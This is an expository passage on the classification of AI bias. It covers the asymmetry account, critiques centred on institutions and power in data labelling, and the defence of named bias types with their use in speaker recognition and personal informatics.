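Some philosophers look for a single idea behind all these uses. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, adopt the philosopher Thomas Kelly's idea that bias violates a standard of symmetry that matters in the context. A biased coin, for example, is more likely to land on one side than the other. Waters and Honenberger prefer this definition to one that counts any deviation from a standard as bias, which would make every crime a bias because it deviates from the law.

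They divide most AI biases into three classes. Error biases are mismatches between a model and the world, inequality biases are differences in how a system treats groups or data points, and process biases are departures from an ideal way of reasoning. The lender's model is accurate, so it has no error bias, but it treats north and south differently, which is an inequality bias.

Waters and Honenberger also stress that asymmetry is often desirable. A model that learned no difference between sick and healthy patients would be useless. They recommend that anyone who calls a system biased state which symmetry it breaks and whether that is good or bad in the context. This is a useful test of a vague accusation, but it doesn't replace a list of sources of bias. A builder who knows that a model treats two neighbourhoods differently still doesn't know whether to change the labels, the sample or the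 way a court uses the score.

### Institutions and power

Another criticism is that lists of human errors draw attention away from the organisations where people make them. Schwartz and colleagues write that efforts to reduce AI bias focus on datasets and algorithms and overlook institutions and society. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found only 13 papers on bias that enters through human decisions about a system's requirements, design and use. It suggests that researchers may consider this bias less important, or find it harder to measure, than bias in data and models.

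In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data: Why Talk About Bias When We Mean Power?* (2022), Miceli, Posada and Yang make the stronger argument that researchers should look at the companies that commission data and the working conditions of the people who label it. Suppose a company tells its annotators to mark all slang as toxic and docks their pay if they disagree. Calling the resulting labels annotator bias would blame people who had no choice, and training them to recognise their own prejudices would not change the labels.

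This is a good objection to any list that traces bias no further than the annotator, but it is weaker against lists in general, because NIST's list includes institutional bias and still sorts bias into types. Broad terms such as "power" also need to be made more specific before anyone can act on them. In the slang example, an investigator would have to read the labelling instructions, find out who wrote them and check how the company pays its annotators.

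Suresh and Guttag defend named types on similar grounds. They argue that "biased data" is too broad a diagnosis to suggest a remedy, and that a precise name reveals the assumptions behind a proposed remedy. Someone who collects more examples, for instance, assumes that the labels are sound. A named type can also show who has to act. A developer can test a model separately on each group to look for aggregation bias, while a court has to decide which uses of a risk score to allow.

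Researchers have used the seven sources to plan investigations in different fields. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applied them to systems that recognise people by their voices, and *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics* (2023) applied them to personal informatics, the data people collect about themselves, for example with fitness trackers. These studies show that the list can be used beyond its original examples. They would be stronger evidence for sorting bias into types if a second team had investigated the same systems without a list and found fewer faults.

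Suresh and Guttag give no checklist of remedies, because a checklist might imply that a complete set of solutions exists. Naming a fault also does not give anyone the authority to correct it. A data scientist can show that southerners default more often because banks once refused to lend to their families, but only the lender's management can decide to offer them different terms.
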